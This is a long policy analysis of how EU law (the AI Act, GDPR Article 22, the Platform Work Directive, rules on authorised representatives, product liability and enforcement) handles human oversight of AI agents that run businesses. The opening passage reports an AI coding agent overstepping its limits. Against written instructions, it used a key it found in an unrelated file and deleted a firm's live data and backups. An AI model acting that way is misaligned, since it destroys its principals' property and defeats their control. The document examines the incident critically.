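According to Crane, the agent was doing routine work in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes, when it ran into a problem with its login credentials. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It searched for a key that would let it do so and found one in an unrelated file. It then sent a single command that, in nine seconds, deleted the live data and the backups stored with it.

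Crane's account identifies several missing protections:

- **Limited permissions.** PocketOS had created the key to manage web domains, but Railway's keys also gave access to destructive operations.
- **Separation.** An agent working on a test copy could reach the live system.
- **Confirmation.** Railway's interface carried out the command without asking anyone to approve it.
- **Independent backups.** Railway kept the volume's backups in the same volume, and the most recent copy elsewhere was three months old.

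The agent was under written instructions not to run destructive commands unless the user requested them. When Crane asked why it had run one anyway, it listed the rules it had broken. Its answer is weak evidence of what caused the error, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation of its conduct whether or not the explanation is true.

Crane mainly blamed Cursor and Railway, but he had an obvious interest in doing so because his company had left a powerful key where the agent could find it. Railway later recovered the data and changed the interface to delay deletions. The delay gives a person time to notice, whereas nine seconds was too short for a stop button to help. Articles 14 and 26 would not have required any of these protections, since writing software is not a high-risk use.

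### What individual cases can establish

A single case can show that a failure is possible and sometimes how it happened. The PocketOS deletion shows that a written prohibition may not stop an agent that holds the wrong key, and the onion contract shows that a well-informed bystander can stop an illegal deal. Neither case shows how often such things happen, because nobody has counted the agents that behaved properly or the errors that no one noticed.

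The published cases are also an unrepresentative sample. Andon Labs studies failures and has good reason to report them, and newspapers like stories about AI managers making mistakes such as ordering too many napkins. A commercial firm would usually have no reason to disclose that it had prevented a disaster or failed to prevent one.

Most of these agents were also bad at business. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) found that none of its agents had made a meaningful profit, even though its staff regularly intervened. That may be changing. Lukas Petersson, a founder of Andon Labs, told Fortune (2026) that AI could already run a vending machine business without people and might run something like Walmart in two years. He also said that agents become overwhelmed when given a hundred tasks at once.

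A café that loses nearly all its money in three months is also easy to notice, so these cases provide almost no evidence about whether a director would notice gradual drift in a shop whose profits kept rising.

### What companies disclose about their agents

The *2025 AI Agent Index*, which Staufer and colleagues published in early 2026, records what developers disclosed about 30 prominent agents, including chat assistants, web-browsing agents and tools for automating office work. The researchers found no published results from internal safety tests for 25 of the 30, and no information on testing by outsiders for 23. Developers had published safety evaluations of the agent itself, as opposed to the underlying model, for only four of the 13 most autonomous agents.

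Oversight also varied with the type of product. Chat assistants usually wait for the user between steps, while browser agents may take many actions in a row with little opportunity for the user to intervene. Staufer and colleagues found no documented way to stop some agents during a run, and some business platforms documented only a way to stop all agents at once. If the example shop rented such a platform, its director could not suspend the courier agent without also stopping replies to customers.

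An index of public documents can't establish how the products behave. A company may have tested its agent thoroughly and published nothing, and an agent may have a stop button that its manual doesn't mention. But a small business choosing an agent has little other information, and the Act's rules on instructions for use don't apply to agents that are not high-risk, such as the shop's buying agent.

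### When European courts count a human as involved

Companies, particularly taxi and delivery platforms, were using software to manage people long before AI agents ran shops. European courts have therefore already had to decide whether a company's human reviewers were really making decisions.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. A company that relies on the contract or consent exception must still let people obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

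The word "solely" gives companies a reason to add a human at the end of the process. Under the AI Act, by contrast, adding a reviewer does not change whether a system is high-risk. If any human signature were enough, the example shop could avoid Article 22 by paying somebody to click "approve" each time its agent dropped a courier.

The EU Court of Justice made this harder in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023 (case C-634/21). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. After a lender refused her a loan, a woman asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision. The Court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract.

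If SCHUFA had won, there might have been no company that had to explain the decision properly, because the lender did not know how the score worked and the agency did not grant loans. The example shop could face the same question about its credit agent. Having a human make the final decision would not necessarily take the scoring outside Article 22 if that person nearly always refuses instalments to buyers with low scores. The Court did not say how often a person must depart from a score before they are no longer drawing strongly on it.

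In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal looked more closely at the reviewers. Uber had closed several drivers' accounts after its software flagged signs of fraud. The company said a specialist team had examined each case, and a lower court had accepted this in 2021. The appeal court found that Uber had not shown that its employees did more than a largely symbolic check, and that the drivers had no chance to give their side to the people deciding.

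In a parallel case, the same court ordered Ola, another ride-hailing company, to disclose information about its automated systems, including fraud scores and earnings profiles. Drivers needed this information to challenge decisions, and the companies could not withhold all of it as a trade secret.

These rulings come closer than the AI Act to testing whether human oversight is real. A company has to produce evidence of what its reviewers knew and did, not just their job titles. The San Francisco dismissal would probably meet this standard fairly well, because people at the lab knew the worker's record and discussed it before acting. But Article 22 works mainly after somebody has lost their income and found the means to sue. It also protects only individuals, so it would not help a company whose supply contract the shop's agent had cancelled.

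### The Platform Work Directive

The EU has since written stricter rules for work platforms in the Platform Work Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2831. It covers companies that use automated systems to organise work that individuals do for customers through an app or website. Most of its rules on automated management protect self-employed people as well as employees.

Article 10 of the Platform Work Directive requires platforms to evaluate the effects of their automated decisions on workers at least every two years, with workers' representatives. Platforms must have enough staff to do this, and those staff need the competence, training and authority to override the system. Unlike the AI Act, the directive also protects these staff from dismissal or other punishment for doing their job. That protection matters because the recruiters and lenders in the Joint Research Centre's experiment were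 reluctant to challenge their employers' guidelines even when nobody was threatening their jobs.

Article 10(5) of the directive requires platforms to have a human make any decision to restrict, suspend or end a worker's contract or account, or any other decision that does equivalent harm. The AI Act would let the example shop's agent drop couriers as long as an overseer could step in, but if the directive applied, the agent could only recommend dropping them.

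Article 11 of the Platform Work Directive requires platforms to explain significant automated decisions to workers and provide a contact person to discuss them with. A platform must give written reasons for the most serious decisions, such as suspending an account or refusing payment. If a worker asks for a review, the platform must reply within two weeks, and if the decision violated the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or pay compensation. A courier would therefore know who to talk to at the company, which neither Article 26 nor Article 27 of the AI Act guarantees.

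These would be good models for an accountable-human mandate, but only for part of a business. The directive does not cover the shop's prices, stock or supplier contracts. It may not cover the couriers either, because the shop mainly sells its own goods, and a court would have to decide whether organising deliveries was an essential part of its service. The Stockholm baristas have ordinary café jobs and are almost certainly not platform workers.

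The directive also does not guarantee that the human decides carefully. A platform could have a junior employee handle 200 recommended suspensions a day, approving each with a click. The Amsterdam judgment suggests that a court might not count this as a human decision, but the directive sets no minimum time for considering a case.

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put these rules into national law. If a government missed the deadline, the European Commission can take it to court, but a courier whose account was closed by an algorithm generally cannot rely on the directive directly against a private platform. In the meantime, the courier would have to use Article 22 of the GDPR and any protection in existing national employment law.

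## Authorised representatives and the record of similar duties

Couriers' and customers' rights are harder to enforce against a company outside the EU. If the example shop operates from Singapore and drops a courier in Lyon, French officials cannot inspect its office and may struggle to collect a fine. To address this, the AI Act requires some non-EU companies to appoint an authorised representative in the EU. This duty already applies to providers of general-purpose models, but not yet to providers of high-risk systems. EU privacy, product and platform laws have required similar representatives for longer, so there is some record of how they work.

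### What Articles 22 and 54 require

The Act gives its reason for the duty in a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the text. According to *Recital 82*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, someone in the EU should "under all circumstances" be able to give authorities the information they need about an AI system's compliance.

The European Commission's *Article 22* gives the rules on authorised representatives for high-risk systems, and Mishcon de Reya's *Article 54 Authorised Representatives of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* gives those for general-purpose models. A non-EU provider must appoint its representative by written mandate before making a high-risk system available on the EU market or placing a general-purpose model on it. The provider must also enable the representative to do the job, which mostly means handing over documents. Authorities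 can ask to see the mandate and can write to the representative in addition to, or instead of, the provider.

The mandate can be short. Stephenson Harwood's *The Role of the Authorised Representative under the EU AI Act* (2024) considers an appointment letter sufficient but advises adding a contract on pay, liability and termination.

The mandate must cover these tasks:

| Task | High-risk systems (Article 22) | General-purpose models (Article 54) |
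|---|---|---|
| Check | That the technical documentation and declaration of conformity exist, and that the provider has carried out an appropriate assessment | That the technical documentation exists and the provider has fulfilled its duties |
| Keep for ten years | Those documents, any outside certificate and the provider's contact details | The technical documentation and the provider's contact details |
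| Supply on a reasoned request | Whatever is necessary to show compliance, including logs the provider controls | Whatever is necessary to show compliance |
| Cooperate | In any action by authorities, especially to reduce risks | In any action by authorities, including over systems built on the model |
| Register | The system in the EU database where required, or check the provider's entry | No such task |

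The two articles require very different amounts of checking. For a high-risk system, the representative must confirm that documents exist and that an assessment took place, but not that the documents are accurate. For a model, it must check that the provider has done what the Act requires. Friedl, writing for the law firm Taylor Wessing, notes that this can require access to a wide range of internal documents. A small compliance firm could easily do the first job but would have much more trouble judging whether an AI laboratory had tested its model properly.

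Article 54 exempts providers of open-source models if the licence lets people access, use, modify and distribute the model and the provider publishes the model's parameters and information on its architecture and use. The exemption does not apply to models that pose systemic risk. Article 22 has no such exemption, so a software company that built a high-risk courier agent on a small open model would need a representative even though the model's developer might not. Authorities could download the model and test it themselves, but they might have nobody in the EU to ask how the developer had trained it.

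### Why the representative is not an accountable human

The representative may be a firm, and Stephenson Harwood suggests providers might want to appoint their own EU subsidiary. A subsidiary can get answers quickly from its parent company but is hardly an independent check on it. The representative is at least easy to find, because its name and contact details must appear in the instructions for use, whereas an overseer under Article 26 can remain anonymous.

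Stephenson Harwood also writes that the representative must step into the provider's position to ensure compliance. The tasks in Article 22 are narrower. The representative must cooperate when authorities act to reduce a risk, and it can pass on a regulator's request to switch off the courier agent, but the article does not give it any control over the system.

Under both articles, a representative must end its mandate if it has reason to think that the provider is breaking the Act. It must immediately tell the market surveillance authority or, for a model, the AI Office. This gives regulators a warning from someone who has seen the documents, but leaves them without an EU contact just when they have questions. Neither article sets a deadline for appointing a successor or specifies who keeps the documents in the meantime.

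A provider that wants to keep its EU customers will need a new representative fairly soon. Friedl explains that authorities must restrict or prohibit a system if its provider still fails to appoint one. This threat would do little to pressure a company that was about to leave the EU market anyway.

The representative has a reason to resign early, because authorities can fine it as well as the provider. But the provider pays its fees, so the representative also has a reason not to look too closely at the documents.

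### The shop in Singapore

The Singapore version of the example shop is a deployer, so it does not have to appoint a representative under the AI Act. Suppose it rents its courier agent from an American software company that also has customers in the EU. That company needs a representative, perhaps a compliance firm in Dublin. French officials investigating the dropped courier could ask the Dublin firm for the technical documentation and for any logs that the software company controls. These records might show how the agent scored couriers in general.

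However, the Dublin firm works for the software company and has no authority over the shop. It could not find out what the shop had told the agent to do, obtain logs that only the shop held, or reinstate the courier.

Some companies covered by the Act might not need an authorised representative at all. Article 22 applies to systems that providers make available on the EU market, while Article 2 extends the Act to some companies whose systems only produce output used in the EU. A software company that sold its agent only to Asian retailers could argue that it had never made the agent available in the EU, even if one of those retailers used it to direct couriers in Lyon. A shop that built its own agent could make the same argument, because it supplies the agent to nobody. The words "under all circumstances" in Recital 82 support a broader reading, but a recital cannot create a duty that the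 article leaves out.

### Privacy law and a website nobody could locate

The GDPR does apply this kind of duty to the shop itself. Article 27 covers non-EU companies that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. It applies both to the company that decides how to use the data and to firms that process data for it. The exception for occasional, low-risk processing would not cover the shop, which handles customers' orders and couriers' ratings every day. The shop would have to name its representative in its privacy notice, so the courier in Lyon would at least have an address to write to.

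The best-known penalty under this rule concerned Locatefamily.com, a free website that published people's addresses and phone numbers, including those of about 700,000 Dutch residents. According to the Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Fine of 525,000 euros for Locatefamily.com* (2021), people struggled to get their details removed, partly because the company had no EU representative. The authority received dozens of complaints. It ordered the company to appoint a representative by 18 March 2021 or pay a further €20,000 for every two weeks of delay, up to €120,000. When the authority announced the fine in May, the company had not confirmed whether it had appointed one.

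The regulator never established where the company was, even though nine other European regulators and the Canadian one helped with the investigation. According to Wilson Sonsini's *Locatefamily.com Fined EUR 525,000 for Failure to Appoint an EU Representative* (2021), research into the company's web host suggested it was in Canada, and the regulator might be unable to enforce the decision if the company ignored it.

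The website's operator did answer the Dutch authority's questions, though, arguing that it did not offer services in the EU. In most cases it also deleted people's data after the authority intervened. A representative would have made both easier, but the power to fine the company for lacking one had little effect because nobody could find the company.

WhatsApp responded differently when the Dutch authority took similar action against it under an older law in 2014. Wilson Sonsini reports that WhatsApp had set up an establishment in Ireland before the fine became final, so it no longer needed a representative. Two cases cannot show how companies usually respond, but one would expect this difference between a company building a business in Europe and one with no known presence there.

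### Can people sue the representative?

The GDPR's recitals suggest that a representative should face "enforcement proceedings" if the company it represents breaks the law, which left unclear whether the representative could be held liable for the company's breach. Mishcon de Reya's *No direct liability for EU representatives under GDPR says EDPB* describes how the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, changed its position. Its final guidance, adopted in November 2019, rejected the idea that a representative is liable in the company's place. Regulators can send the representative notices and penalties addressed to the company, but the representative is directly liable only for its own duties, such as keeping records and giving regulators information.

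A firm can act as representative for many companies, and the guidance also recommends, but does not require, that it put one individual in charge of each client. This is the closest these rules come to naming a human.

An English court reached a similar view of liability in *Rondon v LexisNexis Risk Solutions*. An American company, World Compliance, kept a database to help businesses detect money laundering, and the businessman Sansó Rondón objected to his profile in it. He sued the company's British representative, LexisNexis Risk Solutions, for compensation and for steps to have the data erased. The Law Gazette's *Rondon v LexisNexis Risk Solutions UK Ltd* (2021) records that the High Court struck out the claim in May 2021.

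5 Essex Chambers' *Article 27 representatives are not liable for the acts of controllers* quotes Mrs Justice Collins Rice describing the representative's role as "active rather than passive", with a focus on local transparency and cooperation with regulators. But she found no support in the text of the law for making representatives liable for everything, which would force foreign companies to bring their entire liability onshore before they could lawfully handle data. 5 Essex Chambers mentioned an outstanding appeal.

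She also had a practical objection. A representative would need to correct or erase the data, or make the company do so, to remedy a breach, and Out-Law's *Data reps not liable for actions of data controllers, says UK judge* reports that she could not find a power to do either in the GDPR. The ruling does not bind EU courts, though the British and EU rules on representatives are almost identical.

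Her practical objection applies equally to AI agents. A representative with no access to the shop's agents cannot stop them, just as one with no access to a database cannot delete a profile. The objection is less convincing against compensation, because paying money does not require access to the company's systems. A legislator could make the representative pay and leave it to recover the cost from the company.

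### Product law: a required name that is often missing or false

EU product law has the most data on how such a duty works at scale. Since 2021, Article 4 of Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 has barred companies from selling certain products, such as toys and electrical equipment, unless a business in the EU takes on set tasks. The General Product Safety Regulation extended this rule in December 2024 to consumer goods without product-specific rules. This "responsible person", usually a company, can be an EU manufacturer, an importer or an authorised representative. If there is none, it can be a fulfilment service provider, which stores, packs and sends other companies' goods. The responsible person must keep or obtain the safety documents, warn authorities of risks and make sure that somebody corrects a non-compliant product.

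These tasks go beyond those in the AI Act, since they include getting the problem fixed. They also matter to the example shop in Singapore, because somebody in the EU must take them on for the goods it sends there.

In spring 2025, national authorities checked 1,741 online offers of childcare articles on 47 marketplaces. The European Commission's *Summary results of the first product safety sweep* reports that 68% gave full details of the responsible person, 4% gave partial details and 28% gave none. Full details appeared in 81% of offers on the five largest marketplaces, including Amazon and Temu, but in only 38% of offers on the smaller ones.

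National authorities found that some of the named responsible persons had wrong details, some did not exist, and some were real businesses that did not know a seller had named them. The Commission does not say how common this was. The authorities mainly checked what the listings displayed, so the 68% includes any false names they did not detect. It also does not measure how many responsible persons would have answered a letter or produced a safety file.

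A second check, in 2026, covered nearly 1,700 offers of childcare and gym products. The Brussels Times' *EU spotlights progress in product safety rules, but 42% listings fall short* (2026) reports that 42% lacked required information. That figure includes missing information unrelated to the responsible person, and the products differed from those in the first check, so it does not show that representation had got worse.

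Marketplaces' own compliance improved much more. The share that had registered with the EU's safety portal and named a contact for authorities rose from 53% to 91%, and every marketplace checked had a contact point for consumers, up from 64%. The two checks covered different sets of marketplaces, which may explain some of the change. Still, authorities can pursue a few dozen marketplaces much more easily than the thousands of sellers who use them.

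Marketplaces can also remove a listing themselves, whereas a representative may only be able to ask the seller to do so. During the 2025 check, authorities sent marketplaces 252 orders about dangerous products or missing information, and the marketplaces responded to 79%, usually within two working days. However, authorities saw ten products or listings reappear after removal.

Several groups want stronger rules. BEUC, which represents consumer organisations, argues in *EU must step up its efforts* (2026) that goods sold through online marketplaces often have no responsible person in practice, and that the marketplace should be liable if nobody else ensures safety. The retail association EuroCommerce (2026) wants a system of certified representatives for goods that consumers order directly from outside the EU, because no business in the EU now has full responsibility for them. Its members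 compete with those imports, so they would benefit from stricter rules, but the authorities' findings support the complaint. Orgalim, which represents technology manufacturers, asks for checks on the information companies give about their representatives.

The European Parliament has asked the Commission to speed up its assessment of how well the responsible-person rules work. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026), the Commission planned to propose reforms to market surveillance in the third quarter of 2026.

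### A representative with powers and liability

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online intermediaries such as social networks and marketplaces, addresses both problems in the Rondon case. Under Article 13, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, a non-EU provider must give its legal representative enough power and resources to cooperate with authorities and comply with their decisions. The representative can be held liable when the provider breaks the DSA, and the provider remains liable too. The example shop would need such a representative only if it let other sellers use its site, because a retailer that sells only its own goods is not an intermediary.

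The representative's location also decides which country's regulator is in charge. The German Digital Services Coordinator's *Activity report 2025* (2026) describes one case in which a foreign regulator suspected breaches by a provider with a representative in Germany and asked the German authority to investigate. This rule saves regulators from arguing over who should act, but it also lets a provider choose its regulator by choosing in which of the countries it serves to appoint a representative.

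It is too early to say whether liability makes these representatives more useful. The German coordinator opened 26 procedures in 2025 and closed eight after providers quickly fixed the problems, but these figures also include companies based in Germany. It issued no orders or fines to providers or representatives that year.

Liability should affect who is willing to act as a representative and how much they charge. Mishcon de Reya reports that even under the GDPR, representatives had tried to negotiate large indemnities while their liability was uncertain. A firm that might have to pay for the example shop's mistakes would probably want to see the agents' logs, limit what the agents could do, or demand a deposit. It might refuse a shop with no human in charge. This could produce better oversight than an inspector with hundreds of companies to check. But the shop could hire a newly formed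 company with no assets, and Article 13 does not require a representative to carry insurance.

### When a representative must pay for damage

The new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, makes some authorised representatives liable to the people a product harms. The 1985 directive it replaces made producers, importers and sometimes suppliers liable, but not authorised representatives. The new directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, so there are no cases yet. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, but excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

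Under Article 8 of the new directive, someone harmed by a defective product can claim against its manufacturer. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can also claim against the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative. If there is no importer or authorised representative in the EU, a fulfilment service provider can be liable. A distributor becomes liable if the victim asks it to identify one of these businesses, or its own supplier in the EU, and it does not do so within a month. A marketplace can be liable in the same way if it appears to consumers to be the seller.

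A victim must generally prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but does not have to show that the representative did anything wrong. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence and, in technically difficult cases, can presume some of the points the victim must prove. A contract between the representative and the manufacturer cannot reduce what the victim is owed, but it can determine which of the two ultimately bears the cost.

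The directive defines an authorised representative as someone in the EU with a manufacturer's written mandate to carry out specified tasks. A representative under Article 22 of the AI Act appears to fit this definition, because the directive's recitals treat the provider of an AI system as its manufacturer. If a defect in the American company's software sent the courier in Lyon the wrong way down a one-way street and a van hit him, he could sue the company's representative in Dublin. That firm may not have expected to be sued when it agreed to store documents.

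He could not sue it under the directive for being dropped. Only natural persons can claim, and only for death or injury, damage to property not used exclusively for work, or loss of non-professional data. The directive does not cover lost income without such damage, or discrimination by itself. A supplier that lost money because the shop's agent cancelled a contract would have no claim either. The directive therefore excludes most of the harm that an AI-run retailer could cause through its own decisions.

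### What separated a useful contact from a postal address

The most important factor seems to have been whether authorities could take away something the company wanted. WhatsApp and the large marketplaces had EU users to lose, whereas the Dutch authority had no obvious way to put pressure on Locatefamily.com. Authorities that can block a company's sales can achieve something through even a weak representative, but if they lack that power, the company may ignore even a good one.

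Verification matters almost as much. Product law lets sellers name a representative without anyone checking in advance, and some of the names turned out to be fictitious. An AI agent setting up a shop could enter a made-up name in seconds. The simplest safeguard would be to have representatives confirm their appointment with an authority before sales begin.

The case for giving representatives powers and liability, as the DSA does, is strong in theory but still lacks evidence. This approach also burdens sellers, small ones most. National Law Review's *EU Environmental Omnibus Package Impacts Packaging* (2026) reports that the Commission proposed in December 2025 to suspend rules on appointing representatives for battery waste, as part of a package to reduce administrative burdens.

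Less than a year later, the Commission proposed a similar duty. Xinhua's *EU proposes stronger online consumer protections, direct fining powers* (2026) describes a plan of 11 November to make non-EU companies appoint a legal representative to cooperate with consumer authorities. The plan would also let the Commission investigate large cases and impose fines itself. If Parliament and the Council agree, the Singapore shop could need a representative for its adverts and its treatment of customers, for which the AI Act requires no overseer.

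None of these laws requires the representative to be a human or to know what the business is doing from day to day. The shop could appoint a reputable, well-insured firm in Dublin that answered every official letter within a week and still have nobody watching its AI agents.

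## Who enforces the duties and with what means

If the example shop never appoints an overseer for its courier agent, the duty has no effect unless somebody finds out and acts. The Act divides enforcement between national authorities and the European Commission. The Digital Omnibus moved some of it to the Commission, and both the Commission and the national authorities are short of staff.

### Who supervises whom after the Digital Omnibus

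National market surveillance authorities still supervise most AI systems, but the amended Article 75, in Osborne Clarke's copy of the Act, gives the AI Office sole charge of two groups of systems, in addition to general-purpose models. The first group is systems built on a general-purpose model by the company or corporate group that developed the model, with exceptions including AI in regulated products, critical infrastructure and much of finance. The second is systems that are part of the very large online platforms and search engines designated under the DSA.

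These powers mainly concern providers. A deployer comes under the AI Office only if it is also the provider or belongs to the same group. The authority responsible for the shop's courier agent therefore depends on who built it:

| Arrangement | Who supervises the model | Who supervises the agent's provider | Who supervises the shop as deployer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A software company builds the agent on a laboratory's model and rents it to the shop | AI Office | National authority | National authority |
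| The laboratory builds the agent itself and rents it to the shop | AI Office | AI Office | National authority |
| The shop builds its own agent on the laboratory's model | AI Office | National authority | National authority |
| The laboratory builds the agent and runs the shop | AI Office | AI Office | AI Office |

The arrangement used so far, with three separate companies, is the hardest to investigate. If the agent stops using a courier in Lyon and he complains, the French authority can ask the shop whether it has an overseer. It can also demand the software company's documentation and training data, and its source code if nothing else is enough. But if the agent became harsher because the laboratory had updated the model, the laboratory has the explanation, and the French authority does not supervise it.

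Article 75(3) lets an authority ask the AI Office for help when it cannot finish investigating a high-risk system because it lacks information about the model. The authority must first have made "all appropriate efforts" to get the information itself. The AI Office then has 30 days to supply whatever it considers relevant. The procedure covers only high-risk systems, so it would not help with the shop's buying agent. Every company in the chain is supervised, but no single authority is responsible for the whole chain.

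If the laboratory had built the agent itself, the French authority could still investigate the shop but would have to ask the AI Office to examine the agent's design. The AI Office has up to four months to say whether it will act. Providers only have to keep logs for six months, so if the courier took two months to complain, the laboratory could lawfully have deleted its logs by the time the AI Office answered. The AI Office can order a company to preserve data, but someone would have to ask for that order early.

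Centralising these cases still makes sense, because a small national authority would struggle to assess an agent from a leading laboratory, and 27 authorities might reach different conclusions. The AI Office can also charge companies that break the rules for the cost of the investigation. However, its procedures for this work are not yet settled. The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) responds to rules that are still in draft.

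### How an authority would learn about the shop

The Act's EU database of high-risk systems would not lead an inspector to the shop. Providers must register their systems in it, but deployers must do so only if they are public authorities or act for one. Entries must include the names and contact details of the people who are responsible for registration and can legally represent the company. This is one of the few places where the Act requires a named human, but for the courier agent that person would work for the software company.

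If the shop's credit scoring required a fundamental rights impact assessment, the shop would have to notify the authority of it. Uuk reports that the Commission is consulting on a template for these assessments until 15 January 2027, and that deployers will have to use the final version. The authority would depend on complaints and reports of serious incidents to learn of problems with the courier agent. Providers must normally report serious incidents within 15 days of becoming aware of them, or within ten if somebody has died. If the agent slowly became unfair to couriers, the shop and the software company might never recognise this as an incident.

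### How many authorities exist, and how many people work for them

Member states had until 2 August 2025 to choose their authorities, and most missed the deadline. According to a country-by-country list kept by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, nine of the 27 states had designated both a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority, which approves the bodies that do outside assessments, by 17 June 2026. Twelve had done part of the work, such as drafting a law, and six had designated no authority.

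France and Sweden were both in the middle group. The French government had proposed its consumer protection and anti-fraud directorate as coordinator, and the Swedish government its post and telecoms regulator. So in June, neither the courier in Lyon nor a barista at the Stockholm café had a fully designated national authority for the Act. Both countries have until December 2027, when the overseer duty begins.

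The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) found in March that the Commission's list of national contact points had entries for eight states, but the law firm CMS's *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU* reports that member states complied with their duty to notify authorities. The difference probably comes from what each source counts. The many bodies that already check toys, lifts or medical devices become responsible for the AI in those products by default, but they are little help with an agent that manages couriers. CMS warns that so many authorities could lead to fragmented regulation.

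Article 70 requires states to give the authorities they designate enough permanent staff who understand AI, data protection, cybersecurity and fundamental rights. States must report on these resources to the Commission every two years, but the Act does not require anyone to publish the reports. An outsider therefore cannot easily tell whether an authority has 50 specialists or one official with other duties. The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* notes that the Commission may start infringement proceedings against a state that fails to designate an authority.

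The bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies and data protection authorities, are better established. According to the Future of Life Institute, all 27 member states have identified theirs. An equality body that suspected the courier agent of discrimination could ask to see the documentation and, if the documentation was not enough, request a technical test of the agent. But under the amended Article 77 it must make both requests through the market surveillance authority. In a country that has not appointed one, the equality body would have no authority to send its requests to.

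The AI Office is small too. Its evaluation unit had 36 people in July, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. A New York Times investigation from September, summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, put the Office's AI safety unit at about 40, which may be the same team. AI Founders (2026), in the Czech report *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků*, describes an open letter in which eight think tanks asked for 160 staff by 2030. AI Founders expects enforcement to be selective and based on complaints until then. That seems right for models, but AI Founders exaggerates when it describes 36 officials as regulating AI across the whole EU, since national authorities supervise most AI systems.

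### What an authority can order

Article 79 requires an authority to evaluate an AI system if it has good reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. If the system breaks the Act, the authority gives the responsible company at most 15 working days to fix, withdraw or recall it. If the company does not act, the authority can restrict or ban the system in its own country. If neither the Commission nor another state objects within three months, the measure counts as justified and authorities in other states must take matching steps.

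Withdrawal stops a system from reaching new customers, so the shop's courier agent would keep running. Recall aims to have existing users return the system, take it out of service or disable it. Both suit defective products better than careless users. If the software company's agent is sound but the shop has failed to appoint an overseer, recalling the agent would also punish every customer that did appoint one. The authority would do better to fine the shop and order it to appoint an overseer.

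Article 83 provides a simpler procedure for formal failures, which an inspector can establish from documents. These include a missing declaration of conformity, missing technical documentation, failure to register, and failure to appoint an authorised representative. The authority need not show any danger. It sets a deadline for fixing the problem, and if the problem persists, it must restrict or prohibit the system or have it recalled or withdrawn. The list does not include failure to name a human overseer. A rule requiring an accountable human could easily add that failure, because an official can also check from documents whether a company has named someone.

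Article 82 also lets an authority act against a high-risk system that complies with the Act but still poses a risk to people or other public interests. This power does not extend to systems that are not high-risk. If the shop's pricing or buying agent did harm without breaking a ban or a transparency duty, the authority would have to rely on consumer, competition or product-safety law.

### Fines for a small shop and a new shell company

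Article 99 sets maximum fines according to the type of breach. For large companies, the maximum is the higher of a fixed sum and a percentage of worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year. For small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs), it is the lower of the two. The Digital Omnibus left this rule in place and extended it, except for banned practices, to somewhat larger firms that it calls small mid-caps. For a shop with a turnover of €2 million, the percentages are always lower:

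| Breach | Maximum for a large company | Maximum for the €2 million shop |
|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | €35 million or 7%, whichever is higher | €140,000 |
| Most duties of providers, deployers and representatives, and the transparency duties | €15 million or 3%, whichever is higher | €60,000 |
| Incorrect, incomplete or misleading information to authorities | €7.5 million or 1%, whichever is higher | €20,000 |

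A shop that failed to appoint an overseer would therefore risk a fine of at most €60,000. If a part-time overseer cost €18,000 a year, a director who cared only about money would hire one only when the yearly chance of the maximum fine was above 30%, and authorities normally reserve maximum fines for serious cases. If an inspector wrote to the shop, the director might be tempted to falsely claim to have an overseer, because the lie would add at most €20,000 in fines. An order to stop using the agent would be a bigger threat, since the shop would then have to manage its couriers by hand.

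A newly founded shell company is an even harder case. It had no turnover in the preceding financial year, and 3% of nothing is nothing. If the lower figure applies, the maximum fine is zero, and the amended text contains no minimum that would prevent this. An authority has some replies:

- If the company did not exist in the preceding year, there is no percentage to compare, so only the fixed sum of €15 million remains.
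- Article 99 requires penalties to be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive", which a maximum of zero could never be.
- If a larger group owns the shell, the relevant "undertaking" could be the whole group, as it often is in EU competition law.

The first reply would expose a start-up to a much higher maximum fine than an established shop, which is hard to reconcile with a rule meant to protect small firms. The last reply does not help if the owner is a private individual with no other business. Until a court decides, a shell company with no turnover can plausibly claim to be almost immune from fines. AI agents could make this worse by handling the paperwork for a new company whenever the old one has built up turnover.

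The definition of an SME also favours AI-run businesses. To qualify, a company must have fewer than 250 staff and either a turnover of at most €50 million or a balance sheet of at most €43 million. A retailer with no employees that sent goods straight from suppliers to customers might own so little that it could in theory sell €1 billion of goods a year and still be an SME. Its maximum fine for lacking an overseer would then be €15 million instead of €30 million. AI weakens the drafters' reasonable assumption that a company with few staff is small.

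Article 99's list omits Article 27 on impact assessments, Article 86 on explanations, and Article 54 on the representatives of model providers. National law can set penalties for breaches that the list omits. In the cases that the Omnibus gave to the AI Office, however, a breach of any applicable provision can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3%. The AI Office can also impose daily penalties on a company that ignores its orders. None of these fines would normally fall on the overseer or director personally.

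### What the courier can do

Any person or company with grounds to think that a business has broken the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority under Article 85, so a supplier could complain as well as a courier. The authority must take the complaint into account, but the article gives the complainant no right to an investigation or a decision. The European Commission calls complaints an essential contribution to enforcement, which is realistic because little else would bring the shop to an inspector's attention.

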